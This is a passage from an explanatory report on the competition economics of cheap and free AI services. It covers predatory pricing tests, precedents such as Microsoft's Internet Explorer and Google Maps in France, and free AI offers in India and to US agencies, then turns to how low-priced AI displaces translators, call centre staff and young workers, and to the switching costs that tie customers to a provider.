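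The test is less clear-cut in practice, because companies often have several reasons at once, and an offer that would have been profitable anyway can still ruin a rival. It also doesn't account for the effect on people who do the same work. A free translation tool that covered its costs from advertising would easily pass, but the office with four translators might still lay them off.

### Markets with two sides

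In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole studied companies that serve two groups who need each other, such as readers and advertisers. In these multi-sided markets, profit depends on both the total a company charges and how it divides that total between the groups.

Suppose a chatbot costs $1 per user per month to run, and advertisers pay $1.50 a month for each user they can reach. If the chatbot is free, it attracts 100 million users, and each month the company takes in $150 million, spends $100 million and makes $50 million. If the company charges users $1 a month, the chatbot attracts only 20 million, and the company makes $30 million even if advertisers still pay the full $1.50 per user. Giving the chatbot away is therefore more profitable than charging $1, whatever happens to rivals.

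If advertisers paid only 60 cents, the free chatbot would lose $40 million a month, while charging users $1 would earn a profit of $12 million. The company would then need another reason to keep the chatbot free.

Under the European Commission's 2026 Guidelines, officials may count the revenue and costs on both sides of a two-sided market, such as when a dominant social media platform charges advertisers but not users. Because the wording is "may", officials can decide whether to count both sides, and their choice could determine the outcome of a case. If they counted only the users' side, the chatbot in the earlier example would earn nothing and cost $100 million a month to run, so its price would fall into the range that EU law treats as predatory without proof of a plan. If they counted both sides, its revenue would be comfortably above its running cost.

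American law is also unsettled on this point. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider both sides of a payment card network together, but added that they might not need to do so for a newspaper that sells advertisements. A chatbot with advertisements looks more like a newspaper than a payment card network.

The law professor John Newman argued in *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (2015) that competition law generally handles free products badly because its main tools assume a price. To decide which products compete with each other, for example, officials often ask how many customers would leave if the price rose by 5%, but 5% of zero is zero. In 2007 an American judge rejected a claim that Google had monopolised internet search, partly because nobody had alleged that users paid to search. Newman counts the attention and information that users give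 up as a price, so in his view a company that adds more advertisements or collects more data has in effect raised its price.

This seems right in principle but is hard to apply. Officials can measure a three-dollar price increase exactly, but they would struggle to say how much worse off an advertisement leaves viewers, especially if some of them don't mind it.

### Internet Explorer

The best-known case about a free product began after Netscape released its Navigator 1.0 browser in December 1994. Three-quarters of internet users had adopted it within four months, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing software to run in browsers instead of on Windows, which would make it easier for customers to buy a different operating system.

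Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, and included it with Windows at no extra charge. It also gave the browser away to Apple and Unix users. Netscape needed income from its browser to pay for developing it, but Microsoft did not. Bill Gates said, "Our business model works even if all Internet software is free."

Microsoft's free browser gets a mixed result on this test. The browser made Windows more useful, so giving it to Windows customers could have been profitable even if Netscape had thrived. Microsoft's gain from giving it to people who had not bought Windows is less clear, unless the aim was to stop anyone from making money on browsers.

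The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, arguing in part that its free browser amounted to predatory pricing. The trial judge did not hold Microsoft liable on that ground, and the government did not press the point on appeal. In 2001 the appeals court went further, ruling that even a monopolist may offer its product free or pay people to take it, except in the rare case of proven predation.

Microsoft lost on other grounds. The court held that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly through the conditions it attached to the browser:

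- It barred computer makers from removing Internet Explorer.
- It mixed the browser's code with that of Windows, so that customers could not easily separate the two.
- It signed agreements with internet access companies that kept Netscape from reaching their customers.

The court overturned a finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, along with an order to break up the company. It told the lower court to reconsider the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied the two products together, but the government dropped that claim.

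By then Netscape had sold itself to AOL. Microsoft never began charging for Internet Explorer, but without competition it released no major new version between 2001 and 2006, and users were left with an ageing product. Chan and colleagues date the recovery of competition to Firefox in 2004 and Chrome in 2008, which overtook Internet Explorer in about 2012. Both newcomers were also free, and the business of selling browsers did not return.

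### Google's maps in France

Bottin Cartographes, a French mapmaker, charged businesses to put maps on their websites. Google let them do the same with Google Maps for nothing. Bottin sued, and in January 2012 the commercial court in Paris agreed that Google had abused a dominant position by using free maps to eliminate competitors. It awarded Bottin €500,000.

Google appealed. The appeal court asked France's competition authority for an opinion. In November 2015 the court overturned the ruling because it did not accept that Google's free maps were predatory.

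Google had plausible reasons to give maps away that did not depend on driving Bottin out of business. A map on a hotel's website made Google's service more familiar, gave Google a place to show advertisements, and could lead the heaviest users to buy a paid version. Bottin was no better off for this, because it still had to charge for a service that Google gave away.

In 2018 Google cut the free allowance from 25,000 map views a day to about 28,000 a month, and raised the charge for further views from 50 cents to $7 per thousand. A business that had dropped its paid mapmaker years earlier still had alternatives, because volunteers had built OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that anyone may copy, and other companies sold services based on it.

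### Browsers and AI assistants

Chan and colleagues, who work for an economic consulting firm, think the AI market is less likely than the browser market to end up with one winner. They point out that AI companies regularly overtake one another, and that researchers can leave to start new ones, as the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI. They also argue that people use several AI assistants for different tasks, whereas most people used a single browser. But their evidence for this is a report that only one in five AI users has more than one app.

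The difference in running costs matters more for the law. Once Microsoft had written Internet Explorer, another copy cost almost nothing, so a price of zero roughly equaled the variable cost. An AI assistant uses computing power for every answer, so a free one is priced below variable cost unless an investigator counts money from advertisers or subscribers.

Giving AI away gets more expensive the more people use it, which should discourage a company from doing it only to hurt rivals. But the expense favours companies with other income, such as Google, which can also put its assistant in front of people who already use its products. Microsoft had both advantages over Netscape, because it could pay for its browser out of Windows sales and include it with Windows.

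### Free chatbots and free years

Advertising and subscriptions are an ordinary explanation for free chatbots. OpenAI already earned enough from subscribers in 2025 to cover the running cost of its free users, and advertising alone could eventually cover that cost. The company would have reason to keep a free version even if Google and Anthropic were certain to survive, so free chatbots pass the test. However, a small rival with no subscribers or advertisers may be unable to match them.

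A free year of a paid plan is more like a shop's introductory offer. From 4 November 2025, OpenAI gave people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. The plan renews at 399 rupees a month (roughly $4) unless the customer cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

The profit from such an offer depends on how many people stay after the free year. Suppose serving each person costs $1 a month, or $12 for the free year, and each customer who stays pays $4 a month, leaving $3 after costs. If one in four stays, each paying customer must cover four free years, or $48, which takes 16 months. If only one in ten stays, it takes 40 months. A company could reasonably take that risk without expecting any rival to close.

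The first free years ended only in November 2026, so it is too early to know how many people stayed. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI could not count on keeping them. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that in August some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at 99 rupees a month, a quarter of the normal price. The offer could appear after they complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative. A company that had already shut out its rivals would have little reason to offer such a discount.

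Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reported OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that adults on the Free and Go plans would see labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. People who had accepted a free year without advertisements would start seeing them more than two months before the first of those years ended. In Newman's terms, OpenAI raised the price even though these users still paid no money.

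In July 2025 the phone company Airtel offered its 360 million Indian customers a free year of the AI search service Perplexity Pro, worth about 17,000 rupees. Airtel had promised customers would not need a payment card, but six months later some had to add one to keep access, according to Business Today's *From free for a year to card on file* (2026).

*Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that Airtel closed the offer to new customers in January 2026 and replaced it with a year of Adobe's design software. Airtel evidently wanted something to attract phone customers and cared little whether it was AI. For Perplexity, the offer was a way to find future subscribers.

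Some of those people probably started paying. Sacra found that Perplexity's Indian revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases was roughly 60% higher between February and mid-August 2026 than while the offer was open. But few Airtel customers had reason to pay while they could get the plan free, so revenue may have risen from a very low level. Sacra also warns that the figures do not separate people who chose to pay from those whose subscriptions renewed automatically.

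In October 2025, Google began giving customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 free months of its AI Pro plan. The first of these subscriptions will expire in spring 2027.

In spring 2025 OpenAI gave American and Canadian university students about two months of ChatGPT Plus for free, and Google gave American students free access to its paid plan until the following year. Most students would not have paid full price, so the companies gave up little revenue. A student who learns to work with one assistant may also later ask an employer for it. There seem to be no public figures on how many students went on to pay for a subscription.

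### One-dollar offers to the US government

The offers to American federal agencies were much larger. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the government, arranged almost free access to three companies' AI. It announced ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), Claude a few days later for "a nominal fee of $1", and then Gemini for 47 cents per agency.

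By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the programme, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). In September, GSA (2026) put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 per employee with access. That figure probably overstates what the companies gave up, because few agencies would have bought AI for everyone at the normal price.

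American purchasing rules use the term "buying in" for bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the money on later contracts. The company recovers its loss from the same customer, so it doesn't need rivals to leave the market. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, expected this to work because staff would find changing tools disruptive. She warned before the deals ended that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

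The companies' next offers were better for the government than that warning implied.

| Service | Price from August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Half the normal price per token for 27 months from 1 October 2026 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off the normal price per token, announced on 27 October 2026 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | The same deal, extended to 28 February 2027 |

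The new ChatGPT and Claude agreements require no minimum purchase. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports the Claude terms, and Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) reports the extension of Google's Gemini deal.

An agency whose staff use $1 million of tokens a year at normal prices would go from paying almost nothing to paying $500,000 for ChatGPT or $600,000 for Claude. That is still well below what other customers pay, but probably above the cost of running the models, which the estimates given earlier put at 15 to 25 cents per dollar of revenue. The companies seem to have used the low price as a long free trial and then moved to a profitable discount. Three of them were bidding for the same customers, so none could expect to drive the other two out, though a smaller developer might have found it hard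 to compete with an offer of $1.

The health department's case supports Tillipman more than the general terms do. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the regulator of medical AI, gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025. When the $1 deal was about to end, the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without inviting other bids and to hold a broader competition later, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). Bruce (2026) reported in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* that the purpose was to keep Claude running for the staff. Less than a year of almost free use was enough for the department to put continuity ahead of comparing prices immediately.

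No public figures yet show whether federal staff use these tools less now that their agencies pay for each token. They may well be using them less, because a few heavy users can account for much of an agency's bill.

### AI added to products people already have

Many people get AI without choosing it, because a company adds it to software they already use. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) describes 90 examples from 53 programs and apps, collected over four months. The exercise-tracking app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts that users could not turn off. The note-taking program Notion put an AI summary in every new database and made it harder to remove than other fields. The researchers looked for such cases and mostly used software they knew, so the examples show how companies do this but not how often.

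Customers may pay for a seemingly free feature through a higher subscription price. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it was raising prices by 43% for individuals and 30% for families on Microsoft 365 subscriptions, which now included its AI assistant Copilot. An American with a personal plan would pay $9.99 a month instead of $6.99. Existing customers could keep the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had not told 2.7 million customers about this plan and that they would find it only if they began to cancel their subscriptions. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

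Adding AI to existing software passes the test if it makes the software worth more or justifies a higher price. As with Internet Explorer, a legal challenge is more likely to succeed against the conditions than against the price. Under EU law, it can be illegal for a dominant company to tie two products even if the second is free and nobody has to use it. The European Commission adds that the company has generally still forced the second product on customers even if it lets them remove it, though this option may reduce the harm to rivals.

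Officials may need to look more closely at the effect on rivals when the added product is free and alternatives are easy to get. That could protect AI companies, since anyone with a browser can open a different chatbot in seconds, but it would protect them less if most people used the assistant that was already there. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused its position by building its AI assistant into WhatsApp.

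### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models also give something away, but anyone who downloads a model keeps it. DeepSeek offers both a free chatbot and open-weight models. It can start charging for the chatbot, fill it with advertisements or close it at any time, but it cannot take back a model that thousands of companies have already copied.

A developer's reasons for releasing a model can be as commercial as Microsoft's were for giving away its browser. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained in 2024 that the company could afford to release its Llama models because selling access to AI was not its business. Free models can hurt companies that do sell access, and some developers may hope they do. But a developer that drove out its rivals this way could not then charge more for models that others had already copied.

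Some licences restrict what people may do with a downloaded model, and somebody must still pay to run it. A small translation office would probably rent the service from a company that runs the model on its own computers. If that company doubled its price, the office could move to another company and keep the same model, whose strengths and mistakes it already knows. A customer leaving a free chatbot would have to start again with a different model.

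## When cheap AI replaces people who did the work

Suppose a translator charges $50 for a task and an AI provider does it equally well for $1. The translator will lose most customers. But the low price caused that loss only if the translator would have kept those customers had the provider charged enough to cover the task's full cost, including a share of development costs.

| Full cost of the AI task | Cheaper supplier at full cost | Effect of the $1 price |
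|---|---|---|
| $5 | AI, by $45 | The translator loses the work with or without it |
| $45 | AI, by $5 | The translator loses the work sooner, but would probably have lost it anyway |
| $70 | The translator, by $20 | The translator loses work that a full-cost price would have left in place |

Only at $70 does the subsidy by itself displace the cheaper supplier. At $5 people lose the work without any predation.

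The $45 case changes if the customer has to spend $10 checking each AI translation but trusts the translator's work. The AI then costs the customer $55 if priced at full cost and $11 at the subsidised price, so the translator would have survived if the AI had not been subsidised. A fair test therefore has to count everything the customer spends to get an acceptable result.

A subsidy does lasting damage mainly when AI's full cost stays above what people charge for long enough that they leave the profession. If the full cost fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, it would drop from $70 to below the translator's $50 in about seven weeks, and the translator would have lost only those weeks of work to the subsidy. Full cost probably falls more slowly, because it includes salaries and research, but even if it only halved each year, it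 would fall below $50 in about six months.

Routine translation is like the $5 case, as the comparison with Canada's bureau suggested, and simple customer service may be too. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, says a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI. Even if the AI's full cost were 50 cents a call, it would still be cheaper than a person. The essay attributes the slow pace of automation to technology that isn't good enough yet.

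Programming is harder to classify. The heaviest users of $200 subscriptions probably cost the providers $2,000 to $3,500 a month, which is well below an American programmer's salary but more than many programmers in India earn. If one such subscription replaced one programmer, which is a big assumption, American employers might save money even without the subsidy, while many Indian employers might save money only because of it.

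### Why competition law rarely counts workers as rivals

Even in the $70 case, the translator would have trouble persuading a competition authority to act. Officials would first define the market, usually by checking whether customers would switch to something else after a small price rise. If the AI's price rose from $1 to $1.10, nobody would hire a $50 translator instead, so officials might conclude that the translator and the AI are in separate markets.

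The answer changes if officials start from the translator, because a price rise from $50 to $55 would send even more customers to the AI. But in a predatory pricing case the AI provider is under investigation, so officials would normally start from its product.

The result also depends on using the subsidised price. If the provider charged its full cost and that was $45, a 10% rise would take the price to $49.50 and remove almost all of its advantage over the translator. If the full cost was $5, the same rise would make no difference. Officials who used full cost instead of the current price would therefore tend to count people as competitors in the cases where the subsidy matters most.

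Some opponents of stricter enforcement already want to count AI and human workers in the same market. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told the US Justice Department that customers can often replace AI products with ones that don't use AI. They give human translators, content creators and customer service staff as examples of AI's direct competitors. They add that many products combine AI with human oversight, which makes the two hard to separate.

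ICLE aims to show that AI companies have less market power than their critics think, and counting translators as competitors would make an AI provider look small. Suppose customers buy 100,000 translations a year, 70,000 from people and 30,000 from AI companies, and one provider makes 60% of the AI sales. Its share of the combined market is 18%, well below the European Commission's rough 40% threshold for dominance. If people's sales fell to 10,000, AI companies sold the other 90,000, and the provider kept 60% of AI sales, its share would be 54%, so it would look dominant only after most of the translators had gone.

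Measuring by revenue makes this worse. If a person costs $50 and the AI costs $1, the provider's share would be about 0.5% at the start and only 9% at the end.

American plaintiffs must also prove antitrust injury, a loss that comes from reduced competition. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), a large maker of bowling equipment had bought failing bowling alleys and kept them open. Rival alleys sued because they would have earned more if the failing ones had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the rivals had lost money only from continued competition. The Court repeated an older principle that the antitrust laws exist to protect competition rather than individual competitors.

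A translator who loses work to AI with a full cost of $5 is in much the same position as the rival alleys, because customers have found a cheaper supplier. If the full cost were $70, a freelance translator would have a better argument, but would still have to show that the provider was likely to recoup its losses. An agency's staff translator would probably fail earlier, because American courts usually treat an employee's loss as a side effect of the employer's. Someone who earned $50,000 a year from 1,000 translations could hardly pay for a case as long as the cigarette dispute.

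### Why people may not come back

Translators might not return even if the provider later raised its price to $50 or more. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit explained why suppliers who leave at one price may not come back at the same price. He studied a firm that must pay to enter a market and cannot predict what its product will sell for. The firm enters only when the price is higher than its running cost plus interest on the cost of entry. Once in, it leaves only when the price falls below its running cost by more than the interest on the cost of leaving. At prices between those two levels, existing firms stay and no new ones enter.

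A temporary fall in price can leave fewer suppliers long after the price has recovered. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that it could be significant even when entry was cheap.

Suppose retraining as a translator costs $60,000 in fees and lost income, and a translator does 1,000 tasks a year. Someone already working stays as long as a task pays $50. A newcomer also has to earn back the cost of training, so the lowest acceptable price is:

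$50 + $60,000 ÷ (1,000 × years the newcomer expects high prices to last)

A newcomer who expects high prices to last two years needs $80 a task, while one who expects them to last ten years needs only $56. With interest at 10%, these figures rise to about $85 and $60. If newcomers fear that the provider will cut its price again after six months, they need $170, so a provider with a reputation for price wars could charge a great deal and still keep people out.

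The gap between what returning translators and newcomers need to charge could make predation profitable when it otherwise wouldn't be. If the AI's full cost is $70 a task and translators can return at $50, the provider can never charge enough to make a profit. If newcomers need $80, it can charge $79 and earn $9 a task, while customers pay $29 more than they did before the AI arrived. The provider lost $69 on each task it sold for $1, so it would need almost eight later tasks to recover each loss, even without interest. It would also need to have no AI rivals with lower costs.

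In the $5 case, competition between AI companies would probably keep the price far below $50. The translators still wouldn't return, but customers would have little reason to want them back unless the AI's quality or terms got worse.

The example may understate the problem, because a newcomer unsure how long high prices will last has another reason to wait. Dixit (1992) notes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms typically wait to invest until the price is well above their long-run average cost.

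By the same reasoning, though, firms also put up with long periods of losses before they give up, which offers some comfort. A translator who expected the subsidy to end might do other work for a year and keep in practice. If getting back into the profession after two years away cost only $5,000, the translator would return for $52.50 a task, even if they expected high prices to last just two years. But few workers have investors who will cover their losses while they wait, and someone who has retired or moved to another career may not return at any likely price.

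Training can also stop abruptly. Suppose a university needs 12 students a year to keep a translation course open. If applications halve from 20 to 10, the university closes the course and no longer produces any graduates. To reopen it, the university would have to find lecturers and students at the same time, and the first new translators would graduate several years later.

### Freelancers, translators and volunteers

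Freelance platforms were among the first places where researchers could measure AI's effect on work, because each job there is a separate contract. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in more and less affected occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the more affected occupations, freelancers' monthly jobs fell by about 2% and their earnings by about 5% relative to the others, and a strong record did not protect them from these losses.

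*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted the jobs that clients advertised and found a larger effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding work had fallen 21% relative to those for work that depends on manual skills. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid better, which is good for experienced freelancers who win them but leaves fewer simple jobs for beginners.

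Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared American local labour markets that used Google Translate to different degrees between 2010 and 2023. For each additional percentage point of use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. They estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs. The public version was free everywhere throughout the period, so price cannot explain why some places used it more than others.

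AI has also drawn people away from Stack Overflow, a free website where volunteers publicly answer programmers' questions. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the other sites.

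The full-cost test gives an odd answer here because the volunteers were free, so the AI would have been more expensive at any positive price. Even so, many programmers would probably have paid a cent or two for an immediate answer. The bigger obstacle might have been opening an account and entering a card number for something they were used to getting free. A free chatbot removed that obstacle, so giving AI away may have mattered more on Stack Overflow than in paid translation. Rising wages also can't attract unpaid volunteers back, and a chatbot's answer does not stay online for the next person with the same problem.

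### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on employees comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

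Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would hurt beginners most.

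AI may not explain all of this. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points. This could mean that something else was hurting graduates, or that AI affects them most because they do the work it is good at. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their figures as estimates of what AI caused, and they found no widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment at the firms rose about 6%, and employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 4%.

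Other American research is divided. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites one study that links AI to rising employment in whole sectors. It also cites Tucker (2026), which found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that decline may have started earlier.

The most direct contrary evidence comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which used the US government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group rises every summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so the paper compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. It found no significant increase in unemployment, either over time or relative to older graduates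 and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but didn't change the result.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. If a graduate wanted to be a programmer but became a nurse's assistant, the household survey would count them as employed, while the payroll data would show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation. Having some job matters a great deal to the graduate, but an office that might need to replace its AI with people in ten years would still have one fewer trained programmer to hire.

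### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because the work is easy to count and companies can move it between countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment rose and fell with other office employment before ChatGPT, but then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing.

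Revelio also tracked people in those middle-income countries who moved to other work. Only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. They would probably need little retraining to return to a call centre, so re-entry should be cheaper than in translation.

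AI may save companies less than the price of an AI-handled call implies. According to Revelio Labs, the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. If AI could handle every call for pennies, the saving would be well over 90%. The difference presumably reflects the cost of paying people to take difficult calls and of connecting AI to each client's systems. If companies save only 25% to 50%, a large rise in AI prices could make some of them reconsider using it.

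The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries, has so far gained jobs in that industry. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times, reports that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. In August 2026, Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) that employment in overseas call centres was still growing fast.

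The Philippine total includes back-office work and stops in 2025, so it doesn't contradict Revelio's global count. Companies may also be automating some calls and moving others from expensive countries to cheap ones. That would fit the full-cost test, because someone who handles a call for $2 is much harder to undercut than someone who charges $10. AI can also make such workers more attractive to employers. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff solve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners.

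Punongbayan warns that a rising job total doesn't measure AI's effect, because hiring might have been stronger without AI. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also discourage hiring, regardless of AI. He is most concerned about newcomers. If AI takes over the simple calls that recruits learn from, employers will need to offer paid apprenticeships or they will eventually run out of experienced staff.

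### Computer science enrolment

Students decide what to study years before they look for work, so enrolment can fall long before a shortage appears. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) compares enrolment at a panel of American colleges and universities with the year before. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year institutions and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment rose 0.2%, so students were choosing other subjects, and enrolment in health courses at four-year institutions grew 6.2%.

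The figures are preliminary and do not record why students changed their minds. AI is an obvious possible cause, but students may also have been reacting to layoffs at technology companies. Part of the graduate decline could be due to a drop in foreign students, who fill many American master's courses in the subject.

If students are avoiding the subject because of AI, they are making the same calculation as in the retraining example. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030 and has to guess what programmers will earn then. A low AI price today affects the decision only if the student expects it to last. News that AI can write most of a company's code probably matters more than whether a subscription costs $200 or $2,000.

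Recovery also has a precedent. American computer science enrolment fell sharply after the technology crash of 2000, took about a decade to come back, and then reached new records. Universities kept most of their departments open during the slump, which made it much easier to expand again. Ten years would still be a long wait for a business that needed programmers immediately.

### Separating price from capability

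None of these studies isolates the effect of selling AI below cost. Most of them compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT was both much more capable than earlier chatbots and free from the start, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of price. An employer that stopped hiring junior programmers in 2024 might have done so even if AI had cost ten times as much. The usual measures of exposure don't resolve this, because they rate what AI can do in each occupation without accounting for its price.

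Researchers would learn more from cases in which the price changed and the model did not. DeepSeek's price increase of August 2026 is one candidate, and the end of the first free years of ChatGPT Go in India is another. If DeepSeek's customers hired more freelancers after the increase than similar businesses that used other models, the earlier low price had probably led them to use AI instead of people. The American federal agencies whose $1 deals have ended may be the easiest to study, because their contracts with outside writers, translators and programmers are largely public.

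Even a clear result would show only how much work returns to people when the price rises. To establish that predatory pricing was responsible, researchers would also need to know the provider's full cost for the same tasks, which no AI company publishes.

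## What keeps customers with an AI provider

An employer that has laid off its translators or programmers can still switch AI providers. But if switching costs are high, a provider can overcharge or mistreat its customers even when it has many competitors.

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) writes that customers face switching costs when they have made an investment specific to one seller that they would have to repeat with another. Examples include learning to use a computer program and buying a printer that takes only its maker's ink.

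### A low price first and a higher one later

Suppose two providers sell an AI service that costs $100 a year per customer to run, and switching providers costs a customer $30 in time and trouble. In the second year, the customer's provider can charge just under $130, because the rival would charge $100 and switching would cost another $30. Both providers foresee that extra $30, so they compete for customers in the first year until the price falls to $70. The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching had cost nothing.

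This is the simplest model in a long survey of the subject, Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*. If the service costs c₁ to provide in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the switching cost is s, then:

first price = c₁ − s

second price = c₂ + s

The switching cost cancels out of the total. Farrell and Klemperer do not consider the low first price predatory. The provider recovers its $30 loss without having to drive out competitors, which was the hardest part of recoupment in the earlier examples.

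An investigator who looked only at prices could easily mistake this pattern for predation, because in both the price starts below cost and ends above it. Unlike in predation, the rival is still in the market in the second year, so the provider cannot charge more than the rival's price plus the customer's cost of switching.

Competition doesn't always hand the later profit back to customers in advance, partly because prices rarely go below zero. If the service cost only $10 a year to run, handing back the whole $30 would mean paying each new customer $20, and many people would take the money and never return. A provider that stops at a price of zero keeps that $20. Providers of free chatbots may be in this position, though they can also compete by making the free version more generous. Or they can spend the expected profit on advertising, which leaves customers worse off even if the providers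 earn nothing extra.

Klemperer reports that switching costs raise profits in most models. Companies concentrate on keeping the customers they have instead of competing for each other's, and buyers who expect to stay for years care less about today's price. But convincing evidence from real markets is scarce.

The two-year example assumes that a provider can charge old and new customers different prices. AI companies do this with free trials and introductory discounts, but their token prices are mostly the same for everyone. With a single price, a provider has to choose between a high one that exploits existing customers and a low one that attracts new ones. The low price is usually the better choice while the market is growing quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times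 what it had been a year earlier, so the company had far more to gain from growth than from charging its existing customers more. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and the balance will then shift towards higher prices. That would also leave more room for newcomers, which have no existing customers to exploit.

### What a customer would have to rebuild

For an individual, the strongest tie may be a chatbot's memory. A chatbot that has stored someone's preferences and past conversations needs less explanation, and it becomes more useful the longer the person stays. But the useful part is often short enough that the person can ask the old chatbot to summarise what it has stored and paste the summary into a new one. Years of conversations are harder to move, because the new provider must be able to read and use the exported file, though portability rules could help. Businesses lose less by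 switching, since they usually keep important records in their own systems.

A business that builds software on a model has to adjust its prompts (the written instructions it sends with each request) to that model's quirks. Suppose it has 200 prompts, and rewriting and testing each one for another model takes an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, for a total of $20,000. If the business spends $10,000 a month on AI and a rival is 20% cheaper, it needs ten months to recover that cost, and by then both models may be obsolete. A business with the same prompts that spends $1 million a month would recover it in about three days. The cost of rewriting prompts therefore discourages switching most among customers with complicated products and small bills.

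Good automatic tests make switching providers easier because they quickly show whether a new model does the job. Providers also weaken their hold on customers when they retire old models. Customers then have to recheck their prompts whether they stay or leave, so leaving adds little work.

Agents are harder to move to another provider. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the accounting system, limits on what it may spend and a record of what it did, and the company's security staff have to approve all of this. Routing software can help by converting requests into the format each provider expects, so changing models may only require changing settings. *The Inference Bottleneck* names LangChain and LiteLLM as examples. But routing software cannot make two models behave alike. A company whose agent depends on one model's special features, or on the amount of text that model can handle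 at once, will still have to rebuild part of the agent.

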